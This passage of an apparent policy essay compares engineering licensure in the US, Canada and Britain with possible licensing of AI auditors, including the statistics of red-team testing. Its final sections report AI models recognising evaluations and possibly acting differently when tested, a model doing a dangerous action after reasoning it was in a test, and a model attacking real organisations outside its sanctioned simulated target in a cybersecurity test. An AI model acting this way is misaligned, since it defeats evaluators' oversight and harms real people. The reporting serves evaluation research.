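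The government has also corrected its earlier statement that applications for higher-risk buildings already needed a fire safety strategy. They need extensive fire safety information, but not that document. So Britain needs one rule that requires the strategy and another that says who may write it. If the law only reserved the writing of the strategy to fire engineers, an owner could avoid hiring one by not commissioning a strategy. The government says the second rule depends on progress with registration and training, so it has to wait until enough people are qualified.

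California reserved school design a month after its earthquake, but Britain hasn't reserved any fire engineering more than nine years after Grenfell. Much of the delay is due to the inquiry, which took seven years. California also already had a title and a body of qualified engineers, while Britain has to create most of that system first.

### The industrial exemption

The largest gap in American engineering licensure is the industrial exemption, which lets engineers employed by manufacturers and similar firms work without a license. California's version, section 6747 of the Professional Engineers Act, covers engineering work by "a manufacturing, mining, public utility, research and development, or other industrial corporation" and by its employees, as long as the work relates to the products, systems or services of the corporation or its affiliates. Consultants, temporary staff and people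 hired through outside contracts count as employees. The exemption doesn't extend to civil engineering, so a carmaker's engineers would need a license to design a bridge to the factory.

The usual defense of the exemption is that a manufacturer doesn't need the state's help to choose its engineers. It sees their work every day, can test prototypes before it sells anything, and can fire people who make serious mistakes. If a product hurts someone, the victim can sue the company, which has far more money than any one engineer. Hundreds of people share the design of a jet engine, so it would also be hard to decide who should sign for it, and a separate regulator already checks the result. Self-interest may also help explain the exemption, since manufacturers employ a lot of engineers and would have had good reason to oppose a law that made hiring them more expensive.

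The exemption helps explain why so few electrical engineers have a license compared with civil engineers. Hur and colleagues also cite an earlier survey that put the civil engineers' share at 44 percent in 1995, compared with 31 percent in 2012. The two figures come from different surveys, so the share may not have fallen. By either figure, most civil engineers have no license, and in California the exemption can't be the reason. Many unlicensed civil engineers work under a licensed one who takes responsibility for the design.

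NSPE (2014) wants states to phase out the exemption and require a license for engineers in responsible charge of work that could affect public health, safety or welfare, whoever employs them. The requirement would not extend to everyone in the design office. The usual case for licensing supports this change, since a family living beside a gas pipeline is in the same danger whether the pipeline's designer works for a consulting firm or for the gas company. NSPE would probably gain members from the change, which is a reason to examine its argument closely but doesn't refute it.

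The legal scholar Paul Spinden criticized the exemption at greater length in *The Enigma of Engineering's Industrial Exemption to Licensure* (2015), whose subtitle calls it "The Exception That Swallowed a Profession". His criticism is hard to answer if licensing is meant to protect the public from incompetent engineers, since the exemption leaves so many engineers unlicensed. Defenders can reply that manufacturers judge their own engineers well, but that protects the public only if manufacturers have enough reason to use that judgment for the public's benefit.

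An accident in Massachusetts in September 2018 showed how this can go wrong. A crew was replacing an old gas main for the utility Columbia Gas in the Merrimack Valley, north of Boston. The lines that sensed the pressure for the surrounding network were still attached to the old main, and the company's work plans had overlooked them. Pressure in the old main fell when the crew took it out of service, so the control equipment fed more and more gas into people's homes. The resulting fires and explosions killed one person and damaged more than 100 buildings.

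Columbia Gas had strong commercial reasons to get the plans right, but the law didn't require a licensed engineer to approve them. A licensed engineer might also have missed the sensing lines. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, urged Massachusetts to end the exemption for public utilities. By the end of the year the state had passed a law requiring a professional engineer's approval for gas work that could endanger the public. As in California in 1933, legislators reserved the kind of work that had just failed and left most other work alone.

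An AI law that copied California's exemption would exempt most of the people the legislature presumably wanted to cover. A frontier developer could readily describe itself as a research and development corporation, and its staff build and test the company's own products. Because the clause treats outside contractors as employees, the developer could argue that the exemption also covers an AI auditor it hired. Lawmakers would need to drop the exemption or, along the lines of NSPE's policy, deny it to anyone in charge of work that could endanger the public.

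### Titles that people already use

Protecting a title can cause problems when the title contains a word in common use, even though it seems like the mildest option. Mats Järlström, who had trained in electrical engineering in Sweden, studied the standard formula for timing yellow lights after a red-light camera in Beaverton, Oregon, caught his wife in 2013. He concluded that the formula gave too little time to drivers who slow down to turn. He shared his findings with several people and with the state engineering board, and described himself as an engineer. The board fined him $500 for practicing engineering without a license and for using the title.

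Järlström sued, and the board conceded that it had violated his rights. In December 2018 a federal judge went further and held that Oregon's restriction on using the word "engineer" alone violated the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech. The judge reasoned that the word has no fixed meaning and that many people without a license use it truthfully, so the word alone isn't misleading. Oregon could still restrict the title "professional engineer".

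The board had objected to Järlström's calculations as well as his title, because Oregon defined the practice of engineering broadly enough to include them. An AI law that reserved "evaluating the safety of AI systems" for license holders might likewise cover academics, journalists and hobbyists who test models and publish what they find. Developers could then use the law to silence some of their most useful critics.

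Canadian provinces protect engineering titles more broadly than most American states. Alberta's regulator, the Association of Professional Engineers and Geoscientists of Alberta, objected when technology companies gave unlicensed staff the title "software engineer". The companies replied that employers elsewhere used the title freely and that the rule made recruiting harder. The regulator took one of them, Jobber, to court, and in November 2023 a judge refused to stop the company from using the title. The judge found that the title didn't imply a license from the regulator, and saw no real danger to the public. The next month the province changed the law so that people could call themselves software engineers without a license.

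Both cases suggest that it is too late to protect "AI engineer", which is already a common job title. "AI auditor" is newer, but plenty of people could fairly claim it. A more specific title, such as "registered AI auditor", would be easier to defend because anyone who misused it would be falsely claiming to be on an official list. Britain's fire engineers may face a similar choice, since the Panel left the exact form of their title to the promised consultation.

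### What an AI license could reserve

A full license for AI needs a reserved act. The law has to define that act clearly enough for developers to know when they need a license holder and for regulators to tell when a developer has proceeded without one. The main candidates are training a model, releasing it and signing a report on its safety.

Licensing the first stage, training, could address dangers that arise before the public has access to a model, such as theft of the weights. But a personal license doesn't suit training well. Hundreds of people may contribute to a model, as they do to a jet engine. Developers also train models in several stages, and other companies adapt published models, so legislators would have to decide how much additional training requires a license. The hardest problem is that whoever signed off on a training run would have to do so before anyone had tested the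 finished model, whereas a structural engineer who signs plans has at least calculated how the building should behave. If a government wants control at this stage, a company license probably makes more sense, since the company can answer for its security and its whole staff.

Release to the public is easier to observe, and by then the developer has test results to examine. It is a little like opening a new building to its occupants. But a developer's own staff can use a model before the public does, so a rule about release would come too late to prevent some accidents and misuse. Developers also update their products often, so the law would have to define which updates count as a new release. It is also unclear who would hold the license. Executives decide when to launch a product, but it would be strange to make them pass an engineering exam. A law could instead require a license holder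 to approve each launch, but that person's pay and promotion may depend on the same executives.

Signing a safety report is closest to the work that engineering laws already reserve. If only the formal signature required a license, the law wouldn't have to define AI engineering or license everyone who does it, and researchers could go on testing models and publishing their criticisms. The British definition of a fire safety strategy is a useful model for the report's contents. A comparable AI report would explain how the developer expects the system to behave when someone tries to misuse it, which safeguards depend on each other, and what the developer will do if the safeguards fail, and it would list the assumptions behind those answers. The Panel wants fire engineers to review their strategies as a building's use changes, and an AI report would need a similar review whenever the developer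 gave a model new tools or trained it further.

Like the fire safety strategy, the report would do little good unless another rule required it. The safety frameworks that some states already require are general plans, while this report would cover a particular model. The law would have to bar the developer from releasing the model, and preferably from using it widely inside the company, without a signed report.

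The signed report seems the most workable of these options for a personal license. It makes a named person responsible for specific claims and leaves the rest of the work open to people without a license. The law could start with the most capable models, much as Britain plans to start with higher-risk buildings. Even then, if lawmakers required the report before there were enough qualified people to sign it, they would have to delay releases or license people who weren't ready.

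## Entry requirements and the attempt to license software engineers

American states require engineers to complete a university degree, two exams and several years of supervised work before they can be licensed. These requirements depend on accredited courses, experienced supervisors and examiners who agree on the right answers, all of which a new occupation may lack. Texas faced this problem after 1998, when it became the first state to license software engineers.

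### The American route

An aspiring professional engineer usually starts with a bachelor's degree from an engineering program accredited by ABET. NCEES, the successor to the national council that state boards formed in 1920, describes this as the most commonly accepted path, though many states offer others. The student takes the Fundamentals of Engineering (FE) exam around graduation. A graduate who passes becomes an "Engineer-in-Training", according to IEEE's *PE Certification* (2025), a guide from the main society for electrical engineers. The graduate then works as an engineer, typically for four years, with growing responsibility and a supervisor who can vouch for the work. The last step is the Principles and Practice of Engineering (PE) exam in a branch such as chemical or civil engineering.

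The exams and the experience test different things. An exam can show in a day that somebody knows how to size a beam, but a supervisor needs much longer to learn whether that person double-checks surprising results or admits mistakes.

Many people never finish the route to licensure. NCEES's *Squared 2024* (2025) counts 53,213 FE exams and 29,359 PE exams in a year. The industrial exemption presumably explains part of the drop.

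Most engineers never have to take another exam after the PE exam. Most states instead require continuing education, usually 10 to 15 hours a year, according to IEEE. Florida requires 18 hours every two years, of which only four must relate to the engineer's area of practice, according to the Florida Board of Professional Engineers' *Why Become a Licensed Engineer?* That may be enough for someone who designs concrete beams, but an AI auditor who spent only four hours catching up every two years would be badly out of date.

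The license is also broader than the exam. In most states it just says "Professional Engineer", and the holder has to judge which jobs to turn down. This breadth was deliberate. In 1931 a committee of the national council recommended that about three-quarters of the written exam be the same for every applicant, and that the certificate not mention a specialty. Calef's *The Relation of the State Registration Law to County Engineers* reproduces the committee's conclusions, including that the exam should "test and qualify the candidate as an engineer, not as a specialist." The committee was partly concerned with status. It argued that engineering could not take its place among the learned professions without written exams, and that engineers who claimed a broad field of practice needed a broad exam to justify it. Software engineers objected to this breadth seventy years later.

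### The structural exam and its pass rates

Structural engineers face a much longer test. By 1960, according to the Illinois Administrative Code, Illinois had its own 16-hour exam, with one paper each on general engineering, reinforced concrete, and structural steel, and a fourth on wood, masonry and foundations. Engineers with at least ten years of experience could ask for an oral exam instead and present the board with drawings of three or more major structures they had designed.

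Illinois switched to national structural exams during the 1980s, and in 2011 a single 16-hour national exam replaced them. Half of it covered vertical forces, mainly gravity, half covered sideways forces from wind and earthquakes, and candidates had to pass both halves. In 2024 NCEES split the exam into four computer-based sections, a broad one and an in-depth one for each kind of force, and required candidates to pass all four. *What in the World Is Going On With the New Computer-Based Structural* (Josephson, 2024) puts the total at 21 hours over at least four days.

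About half of the candidates passed the broad sections at the first administration, but only about 15 percent passed the in-depth ones. Candidates complained that they had too little time and could open only one reference document at a time. The in-depth sections also gave no partial credit. Dekle's *Structural Exam Changes* then announced an extra hour for each in-depth section from spring 2026, which brings the whole exam to 23 hours. In the July 2026 results in NCEES's *Structural*, 37 to 63 percent of first-time candidates passed, depending on the in-depth section. Structural engineers' competence can't have tripled in two years. Some candidates may have prepared better once they knew the format, but the exam itself probably affected the early results as much as the candidates' ability did.

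The same caution applies to comparisons between states. Hur and colleagues collected the overall pass rates that some state boards published and found that California's annual rate averaged about 40 percent, while Idaho's was well above 80 percent. The figures are more than a decade old, and too many states had incomplete data for a national estimate. California also gives civil engineers extra state exams in surveying and earthquake design, which may explain part of the difference. A low pass rate might mean that a board is protecting the public from weak candidates or that it is protecting existing engineers from competition, and the rate alone isn't enough to tell which.

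### People already doing the work

When a state introduces a licensing exam, a grandfathering clause admits people already working in the field on the strength of their past work. Illinois did this in 1915 by excusing anyone who could prove ten years of structural work in the state. It had good reasons to, since these engineers had buildings standing all over Chicago and would probably have fought a law that made them sit an exam to keep their jobs. But ten years of practice mainly proves that clients kept hiring an engineer. A mediocre engineer whose buildings hadn't yet been through a severe storm could have the same record as an excellent one.

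Michigan went further and took the decision away from its board. Under a law that took effect on January 1, 1938, the board had to accept twelve years of active practice as "conclusive evidence" that an applicant was qualified, as long as the person applied within five years. W. J. C. Kaufmann, a Detroit builder, applied on the last possible day, December 31, 1942, with the plans of 18 buildings and six letters of reference. The board turned him down, and at trial the dean of the University of Michigan's engineering college testified about the education an engineer should have. In *Kaufmann v. State Board of Registration for Architects*, Boyles (1946) held for the Michigan Supreme Court that the board had to register Kaufmann because the legislature had not required a degree. The court had said in an earlier case about an architect that the board's opinion of the applicant's competence was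 irrelevant.

England was stricter with its building control inspectors, who check that construction work meets the building regulations. Under the Building Safety Act 2022, which Parliament passed after the Grenfell fire, experienced inspectors had to prove their competence through an independent assessment by April 6, 2024. The register has four classes: class 1 for trainees, class 2 for ordinary inspectors, class 3 for specialists and class 4 for technical managers. The class an inspector needs depends on how complex and risky the building work is.

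As the deadline approached, inspectors warned that too few of them would qualify in time. On March 14, HSE (2024), the safety agency that then housed the building safety regulator, said that 3,261 people had started applications and granted 13 more weeks. The extension covered only existing professionals who had registered in class 1, enrolled in an approved assessment scheme and not failed twice. They could keep doing the work of the class they were trying to reach. Ashcroft (2024) explained in *Why BSR is extending building control registration date* that the regulator feared harm to the construction industry if too few inspectors registered. HSE ruled out any further extension, but in July it let some people who had finished their assessments keep working while they waited for the results.

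By July 30 the register had 4,049 names, according to FM Business Daily's *Registration data reflects Building Control Profession's commitment to high standards* (2024). Only about 2,080 of these people had qualified as inspectors or specialists. The other 1,971 were in class 1 and can generally work only under supervision. (The 516 technical managers in class 4 must also appear in another class, since the first three classes already add up to the total.) Still, the register was working when the deadline passed, and there was no general exemption for long service. The British government intends to be just as strict with fire engineers.

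For AI auditors, a clause like the one in Illinois would be either useless or far too generous. Hardly anyone has spent ten years assessing frontier models, and cutting the requirement to two years would admit nearly everyone now selling AI audits, including the people the law is meant to keep out. The English approach looks better suited to a young field, because people who haven't yet passed, whether new or experienced, can keep working under someone who has.

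### Texas licenses software engineers

In June 1998, the Texas engineering board recognized software engineering as a discipline of its own. For almost four decades it had licensed some software specialists under other headings, such as electrical engineering. It made the change partly because thousands of people had "software engineer" on their business cards, but only licensed engineers could use an engineering title without restriction. Speed (1999), a former executive director of the board, writes in *What Do You Mean I Can't Call Myself a Software Engineer?* that the board worried about the burden this could place on people in the field.

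No software exam existed, so the board required extensive experience instead. Applicants needed a degree in engineering, computer science or another mathematical or scientific subject, and nine references, five of them from licensed engineers. They also needed 16 years of engineering experience, or 12 if they had an accredited engineering degree. In effect, this was grandfathering with no closing date, and the experience requirement excluded everyone under about 35.

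The license affected fewer programmers than the announcement implied. Speed explains that writing software inside a machine or a power system counted as engineering, but writing an accounting program generally did not. Full-time employees working on their own company's products were exempt anyway, as long as they didn't call themselves engineers outside the company, a practice Speed recommended as "title abstinence."

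Some Texans thought the board had moved too soon. The Texas Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (1999) describes a bill that would have stopped the board from regulating software engineers until a national exam existed and Texas universities had offered accredited degrees long enough to produce qualified applicants. The bill would also have exempted anyone already working as a software engineer. The board nevertheless kept its experience-only route until 2006.

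### The case against a license, and for one

The Texas board asked the two main computing societies, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) and the IEEE Computer Society, to help it decide what an exam should cover. The societies had been working together since 1993 to define software engineering as a profession, but they disagreed over the request. The ACM's governing council voted in May 1999 to oppose licensing as premature. In June 2000 the ACM withdrew from the joint committee, which it thought had become preoccupied with licensing.

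White and Simons (2002), in *ACM's Position on the Licensing of Software Engineers*, give two main reasons for opposing licensure. First, software engineers could be licensed only as PEs, and PE candidates had to study fluid mechanics and thermodynamics, which would take time away from more relevant subjects. NCEES could in principle have fixed that by writing a different exam. The second reason was more fundamental, because people would take a license as an authoritative statement that its holder could produce reliable software, and the ACM believed that nobody yet knew enough to make such a promise.

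John Knight and Nancy Leveson chaired an ACM task force on licensing people who write safety-critical software, such as the code in aircraft and medical devices. Their paper *Should Software Engineers Be Licensed?* (2002) reports that the task force unanimously concluded that a PE license would be neither practical nor effective. Examiners typically took three years to update an exam, by which time parts of a software exam would be obsolete. NCEES had also switched to multiple choice after legal challenges from candidates who had lost marks on subjectively graded questions, and the task force doubted that multiple choice could test skill in safety-critical software. A hard exam would have been politically impossible because employers were desperate for programmers, and an easy one would have done little for safety.

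Knight and Leveson also asked which of the many people who work on a program would need the license. They listed designers, coders, testers and managers, and wondered about people who build spreadsheets. This objection is weaker than the others because hundreds of people may work on a bridge too, and, as Knight and Leveson themselves note, only the person who authorizes the design has to be licensed.

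Their argument about knowledge is harder to answer. A licensing exam needs a recorded and fairly complete body of knowledge. A committee was compiling one for software engineering, but it had deliberately left out the specialized knowledge needed for safety-critical systems. An exam based on it would not have covered those systems, which gave the public the most reason to want licensing.

David Parnas, a prominent software researcher and a licensed engineer in Canada, argued instead that software now met the usual conditions for regulating a profession, because mistakes could do great harm and most customers couldn't judge who was competent. He attributed many failures to ignorance or neglect of simple, well-accepted design principles. Plenty of programmers had never heard of these principles, and he thought an exam could at least identify them.

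But Parnas was unhappy with how Canada had licensed software engineers. Ontario had licensed about 300 software specialists by 2002, but most had trained in other branches of engineering and few had studied computer science. Parnas thought that unqualified people with licenses would remain a danger until regulators identified a core body of knowledge and required it. It was also unclear which projects a licensed software engineer had to control.

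Both sides thought the existing PE route tested the wrong things. They disagreed about whether a minimum standard was worth having when nobody could certify real mastery. Medicine had licenses long before doctors could cure most diseases, which supports Parnas's case for a minimum standard. But patients don't usually take a doctor's license as a promise of recovery, whereas a company could easily present a licensed engineer's approval as proof that its software was safe.

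### Eighty-one candidates

In 2006 Texas began requiring a PE exam for every applicant. C+S Engineer's *NCEES approves new P.E. exam in software engineering* reports that this effectively cut software engineers off from licensure, because the only exams were in other branches of engineering. From 2007 NSPE, the Texas board and two IEEE organizations campaigned for a national software exam. Ten state boards wrote letters of support, as NCEES's rules required, and NCEES approved the project in 2009. In its announcement of the exam, NCEES cited a survey in which two-thirds of software engineers favored one.

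*A Principles and Practices Exam Specification to Support Software Engineering Licensure* (Laplante, Kalinowski and Thornton, 2012) describes how the examiners decided what to test. A task force listed the activities and knowledge that software engineers need, then asked practitioners to rate how much each item mattered for protecting the public. The survey went to 4,386 working email addresses and drew 323 complete responses. Licensed engineers submitted 64 of these, a far larger share than in the field as a whole, so people who cared about licensing were probably overrepresented.

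The respondents rated 44 of the 48 knowledge topics as important enough to include. A committee used the results to plan an 80-question exam covering nine areas, including requirements, design and testing. It assigned 12 questions to safety, security and privacy, a larger share than the respondents had suggested. The survey and exam plan were a serious attempt to supply what the critics had said was missing, but the respondents' agreement that a topic matters is weaker support than evidence that people who know it write safer software. Laplante and colleagues expected ten states to require licenses for some software work from 2013, and the others to follow eventually.

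NCEES reported that only 81 people took the software engineering PE exam in its first five annual sittings, and that 19 had registered for the sixth. NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018) reports 15 first-time candidates in April 2017, when the chemical engineering exam had 317 and even naval architecture had 55. NCEES reviews any exam that attracts fewer than 50 first-time candidates in two consecutive sittings. In February 2018, its board decided to discontinue the software exam after the April 2019 sitting.

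The exam's difficulty doesn't seem to have deterred people. In one sitting for which NCEES published results, 63 percent of the 16 first-time candidates passed, not far below the 68 percent pass rate on two of the mechanical engineering exams.

### Why so few people wanted it

The lack of an agreed body of knowledge is a good reason to doubt the license's value, but it doesn't explain well why so few people took the exam. By 2013 candidates had a published list of topics to study, and people will take a mediocre exam if their job depends on it.

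In Britain, software engineers could become chartered without taking an exam in thermodynamics. They needed suitable education, training and experience, and had to pass an interview with a panel of experts. In a sidebar to Speed's article, the consultant Trevor Burridge wrote that after about a decade only a small minority had applied. Employers advertised for people who knew particular programming languages and rarely mentioned chartered status. Burridge suspected that employers didn't ask for the title because so few people had it, and that people didn't get it because employers never asked.

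In the United States, the exemption for industry meant that most of the people the license was intended for didn't need it. Knight and Leveson had predicted that virtually everyone who writes safety-critical software would be exempt as an employee. *The Texas Engineering Practice Act*, part of the Texas Occupations Code, exempts work on products that a business manufactures, expressly including computer software. But it lets the board require a licensed engineer to design and seal certain manufactured products if public safety demands it. Texas therefore had a legal way to reserve some software work, such as the code in a pacemaker, for licensed engineers without repealing the exemption.

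The exemption can't be the whole explanation, because manufacturers also employ many chemical engineers, and 317 people still took that exam. The difference is probably in how people enter the two fields. Chemical engineers normally come out of accredited engineering programs where the FE exam is a familiar step. Tim Miller, who ran exams at NCEES, told NSPE that if software graduates weren't taking the FE, they probably wouldn't take the PE exam either. He added that it was hard to attract candidates when state boards weren't regulating the field.

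A licensing board could have created demand for the license by requiring a licensed engineer's signature on even one common kind of software. Employers would then have needed license holders, and universities would have had a reason to prepare students. Without such a requirement, the license offered a title that most programmers were already using. *A Rice University Perspective on Software Engineering Licensing*, by two professors who had opposed the Texas scheme, reported after four years that the scheme had had "practically no effect, either positive or negative." None of their students had asked about it, though Rice did rename its software engineering course "software construction."

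### What an AI exam could test

An exam for AI auditors would have to draw on what people in the field already agree about, and some of that is ordinary statistics. Suppose a developer asks a model for help with a cyberattack 100 times, and the model refuses every time. An examiner could ask candidates how high the true failure rate might still be. If the model fails with probability p on each attempt, the chance of no failures in 100 independent attempts is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. Setting that equal to 5 percent gives a p of about 3 percent. So the test can't rule out a failure rate of nearly 3 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Over a million such requests, that rate could mean close to 30,000 harmful answers.

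This calculation would make a good exam question, because it has a right answer and would identify people who think that zero failures means zero risk. But the calculation is valid only if the 100 attempts resemble what real attackers would try, and a competent auditor would worry about that first. It is much harder to write a multiple-choice question about whether a set of attacks is realistic, since experts disagree and attackers keep changing their methods.

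Examiners could also test whether candidates can tell from an evaluation record that a model failed only because a software tool crashed, or whether they know which records to request about access to the weights. In a practical exam, examiners could give candidates a model in which they had planted a fault, and see who finds it within a day or two. Knowing the right answer in advance would help the examiners with the kind of legal challenges that pushed NCEES toward multiple choice. The old Illinois oral exam suggests another option, in which candidates defend audits they have already done, though developers would have to let the examiners see confidential reports.

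Such an exam would be hard to keep current. The 1931 committee's preference for fundamentals makes more sense here than it did for software, because statistics and experimental design will outlast any particular model. But the practical part would need new material every few months, whereas NCEES changes the specifications of its structural exam every six to eight years. Auditors would probably have to retake the practical part regularly instead of relying on continuing education.

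### Credentials for AI auditors

Private bodies already sell AI credentials. ISACA, an association of information technology auditors, launched its Advanced in AI Audit certificate in 2025 for people who already hold an auditing qualification. The exam covers AI governance, AI operations, and auditing techniques. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, has offered a certificate in AI governance since 2024 that requires no particular degree or experience. Both are certifications, not licenses, and are aimed mostly at organizations that use AI. Passing either exam gives a regulator little evidence of whether someone could find a dangerous ability in a frontier model.

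The British government wants to turn third-party AI assurance, meaning independent checks on AI systems, into something closer to a profession. In September 2025 its Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published a roadmap for doing so. The department planned to bring together interested organizations to write a voluntary code of ethics, followed by a framework of the skills assessors need, and to work toward a certification or registration scheme later. It also announced an £11 million fund for new assurance methods.

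This order avoids Texas's mistake of offering a license before anyone had agreed what to test. It doesn't create demand for registered assessors. The roadmap didn't propose to make developers hire them, and most employers of British software engineers ignore the respectable voluntary title that has been available since about 1990.

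## What can be checked in a structure and in an AI model

Licensing assumes that a competent person can tell a safe design from an unsafe one. If nobody can, a license shows that its holder passed an exam but does little to protect the public. Structural engineers can judge the safety of most ordinary structures, and a second engineer who repeats the work should get the same answer. AI auditors can also repeat each other's tests, but the results support much weaker conclusions about safety.

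### Checking a beam

A steel floor beam might span six meters and rest on a support at each end, with a design load of 20 kilonewtons (kN) per meter, roughly the weight of two metric tons. To check whether the beam is strong enough in bending, an engineer calculates the bending moment, which is a force multiplied by a distance. The moment is largest at the middle of the span.

The load totals 120 kN, so each support pushes up with 60 kN. On the left half of the beam, the support's push acts three meters from the middle and contributes 60 × 3 = 180 kN·m. The load on that half is also 60 kN, but it is centered only 1.5 meters from the middle, so it takes away 90 kN·m and leaves 90. With w for the load per meter and L for the span, the same steps give a general formula:

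M = wL²/8 = 20 × 6²/8 = 90 kN·m

If the beam can resist 130 kN·m, the load uses 90/130, or 69 percent, of its capacity. The beam passes this check, but the engineer must also check how far it sags, whether it could buckle sideways, and whether its connections will hold.

The 20 kN already includes a safety margin. Engineers multiply each load by a load factor, which is larger for loads that are harder to predict. A common American rule uses 1.2 for the weight of the building itself and 1.6 for people and furniture. A floor that weighs 6 kN per meter and carries 8 kN of people and furniture therefore counts as 1.2 × 6 + 1.6 × 8 = 20 kN. The American steel code also takes 10 percent off the beam's calculated bending strength, so a beam rated at 130 kN·m has a calculated strength of about 144. Without the load factors, the moment would be 63 kN·m, so the load would have to more than double before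 the moment reached the beam's calculated strength.

Building codes specify the loads to assume for an office or a library, the factors to apply and the formulas for strength. Committees of engineers write the codes and revise them after tests and failures. The codes allow some risk. The American researchers who worked out the modern load factors around 1980 aimed for a calculated chance of failure of very roughly one in a thousand over fifty years for an ordinary beam. That figure excludes human errors such as misreading a drawing, which are a good reason to have someone else check the work.

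An engineer checking another engineer's design needs the drawings, the grade of steel and the building code, but doesn't have to trust the first engineer. If their results differ, they can go through the calculations line by line until they find the mistake. This works less well for unusual structures, which two good engineers might analyze differently. It also won't catch a wrong assumption that both share, for example about the ground under the building.

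### Three thousand clean tests

To estimate how often a model will help with a cyberattack, an auditor has to run it many times and count the failures, because no formula can derive that rate from the model's weights. If the model passes all of 3,000 independent tests, the method that gave an upper bound of about 3 percent on the failure rate after 100 refusals gives a bound of about 3/3,000, or 0.1 percent, at the same 95 percent confidence level.

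If people use the model ten million times a day, a failure rate of 0.1 percent allows 10,000 failures a day. The true number might be zero, and the tests can't rule out either number. The first three test counts below come from *R-BED* (2026), a proposed framework for evaluating AI systems, and the last follows from the same rule.

| Tests without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day that the bound allows, at ten million uses |
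|---|---|---|
| 29 | 10% | 1,000,000 |
| 299 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 30 million | 0.00001% | 1 |

The tests also have to be independent. If an evaluator writes 50 harmful requests and rewords each one 60 times, the resulting 3,000 prompts provide far less information than 3,000 different requests would.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) argues that red-team tests are good evidence about common failures and poor evidence about rare ones. AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, and passing all of them is more than enough to rule out a failure rate of 1 percent. But suppose someone thinks failure rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000 are equally likely. If the model passes all 520 prompts, that person's confidence in the higher rate should fall only from 50 percent to about 44 percent.

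Skilled testers can do better than this. Kaur imagines an attack campaign that would succeed 90 percent of the time against an unsafe model and 10 percent of the time against a safe one. One failed campaign would be as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean prompts in a test for a one-in-1,000 failure. This is a decent argument for licensing auditors, because their skill can add more evidence than a longer list of prompts would. However, Kaur invented the 90 and 10 percent figures for illustration. To measure them for a real team, someone would have to have the team attack models already known to be safe or unsafe, much like an exam with planted faults.

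Auditors also lack an agreed code for turning results into a bound. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a proposal for certifying AI systems statistically, uses Hoeffding's inequality, a valid but very cautious formula. For 3,000 clean tests, it gives an upper bound of about 2.2 percent. Two honest auditors using different methods could report bounds that differ by a factor of 22 from the same results. The proposal acknowledges that the cautious method could lead developers to abandon models that are safe enough.

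A testing code could specify both which formula to use and when a developer may stop testing. An ordinary bound can mislead if the developer keeps checking the results and stops when they look good. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) offers a method that avoids this problem. The method keeps a running upper bound on the chance that the next input will cause a failure nobody has seen yet, and the developer may stop once the bound falls below a preset limit. But it assumes that the test inputs come from the same mix as real ones, which no formula can check.

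### Models that recognize tests

A beam carries a test load the same way it carries furniture, but an AI model may respond to signs that it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, tests frontier models before release. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in one test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 percent of cases whether it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether a model misbehaves). A Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought.

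Other models can also tell tests from real use fairly well when asked. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 models could tell which of 746 transcripts came from tests and which came from real use. Each model was scored by how often it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would score 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Within each closed-source family, the newest model did best.

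None of this shows that the models behave differently in tests, since a model might suspect a test and still act as it otherwise would have. The evidence on this is incomplete. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity to look for signs that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice. Anthropic found such signs in 43 percent of Mythos 5.2's automated audit transcripts, compared with 35 percent for Mythos 5.1. cheema criticizes Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how the model's behavior changed as a result.

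In *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark in which models control robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was unsafe in 24 percent of the hazardous episodes where its reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, and in 39 percent of the others. If suspicion caused the difference, test results would make the model look safer than it is. But the episodes that looked like tests may have differed in other ways, and *SayDo* found no systematic effect of suspicion on outcomes. In one episode, the model reasoned that refusing might be the correct behavior in a simulated evaluation, and then did the dangerous pour anyway.

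Suspecting that it is in a simulation may also make a model behave worse. In a UK AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, the earlier Claude Mythos 5 had internet access but was supposed to attack only a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs it took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the test in simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. This reasoning is probably not the whole explanation, because the model also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

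A structural engineer can use a load factor to allow for an unusually heavy crowd, because engineers know roughly how much floor loads vary. An AI auditor has no comparable factor for evaluation awareness, because nobody knows how much it affects test results, or even whether it makes them too favorable or too harsh.

### Updates and shared failures

A floor beam stays much the same for decades unless someone alters the building or water gets in. AI products change much faster. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Fable 5.1 in September and Fable 5.2 in November. Each also had a Mythos version with looser safeguards for vetted customers.

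An AI product can change even if its weights don't. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explained that, at launch, Fable 5's safeguards passed queries on some topics to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. In July, users complained that Fable 5 had become less capable. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that an outside tester found that the weights were the same, but a classifier, a program that sorts requests, was sending the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 describes further changes to the safeguards. An audit report therefore has to identify the weights, safeguards, instructions and tools that the auditor tested.

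Failures can also spread differently in models than in structures. Two bridges by different engineers will rarely contain the same mistake, but every copy of a model has the same weights, so a trick that works on one copy will probably work on the rest. Structures sometimes share a fault, as when more than 100 schools in England had to close some buildings in 2023 because of one type of lightweight concrete. But that concrete deteriorated over decades, while a successful attack on a model can reach thousands of people within hours.

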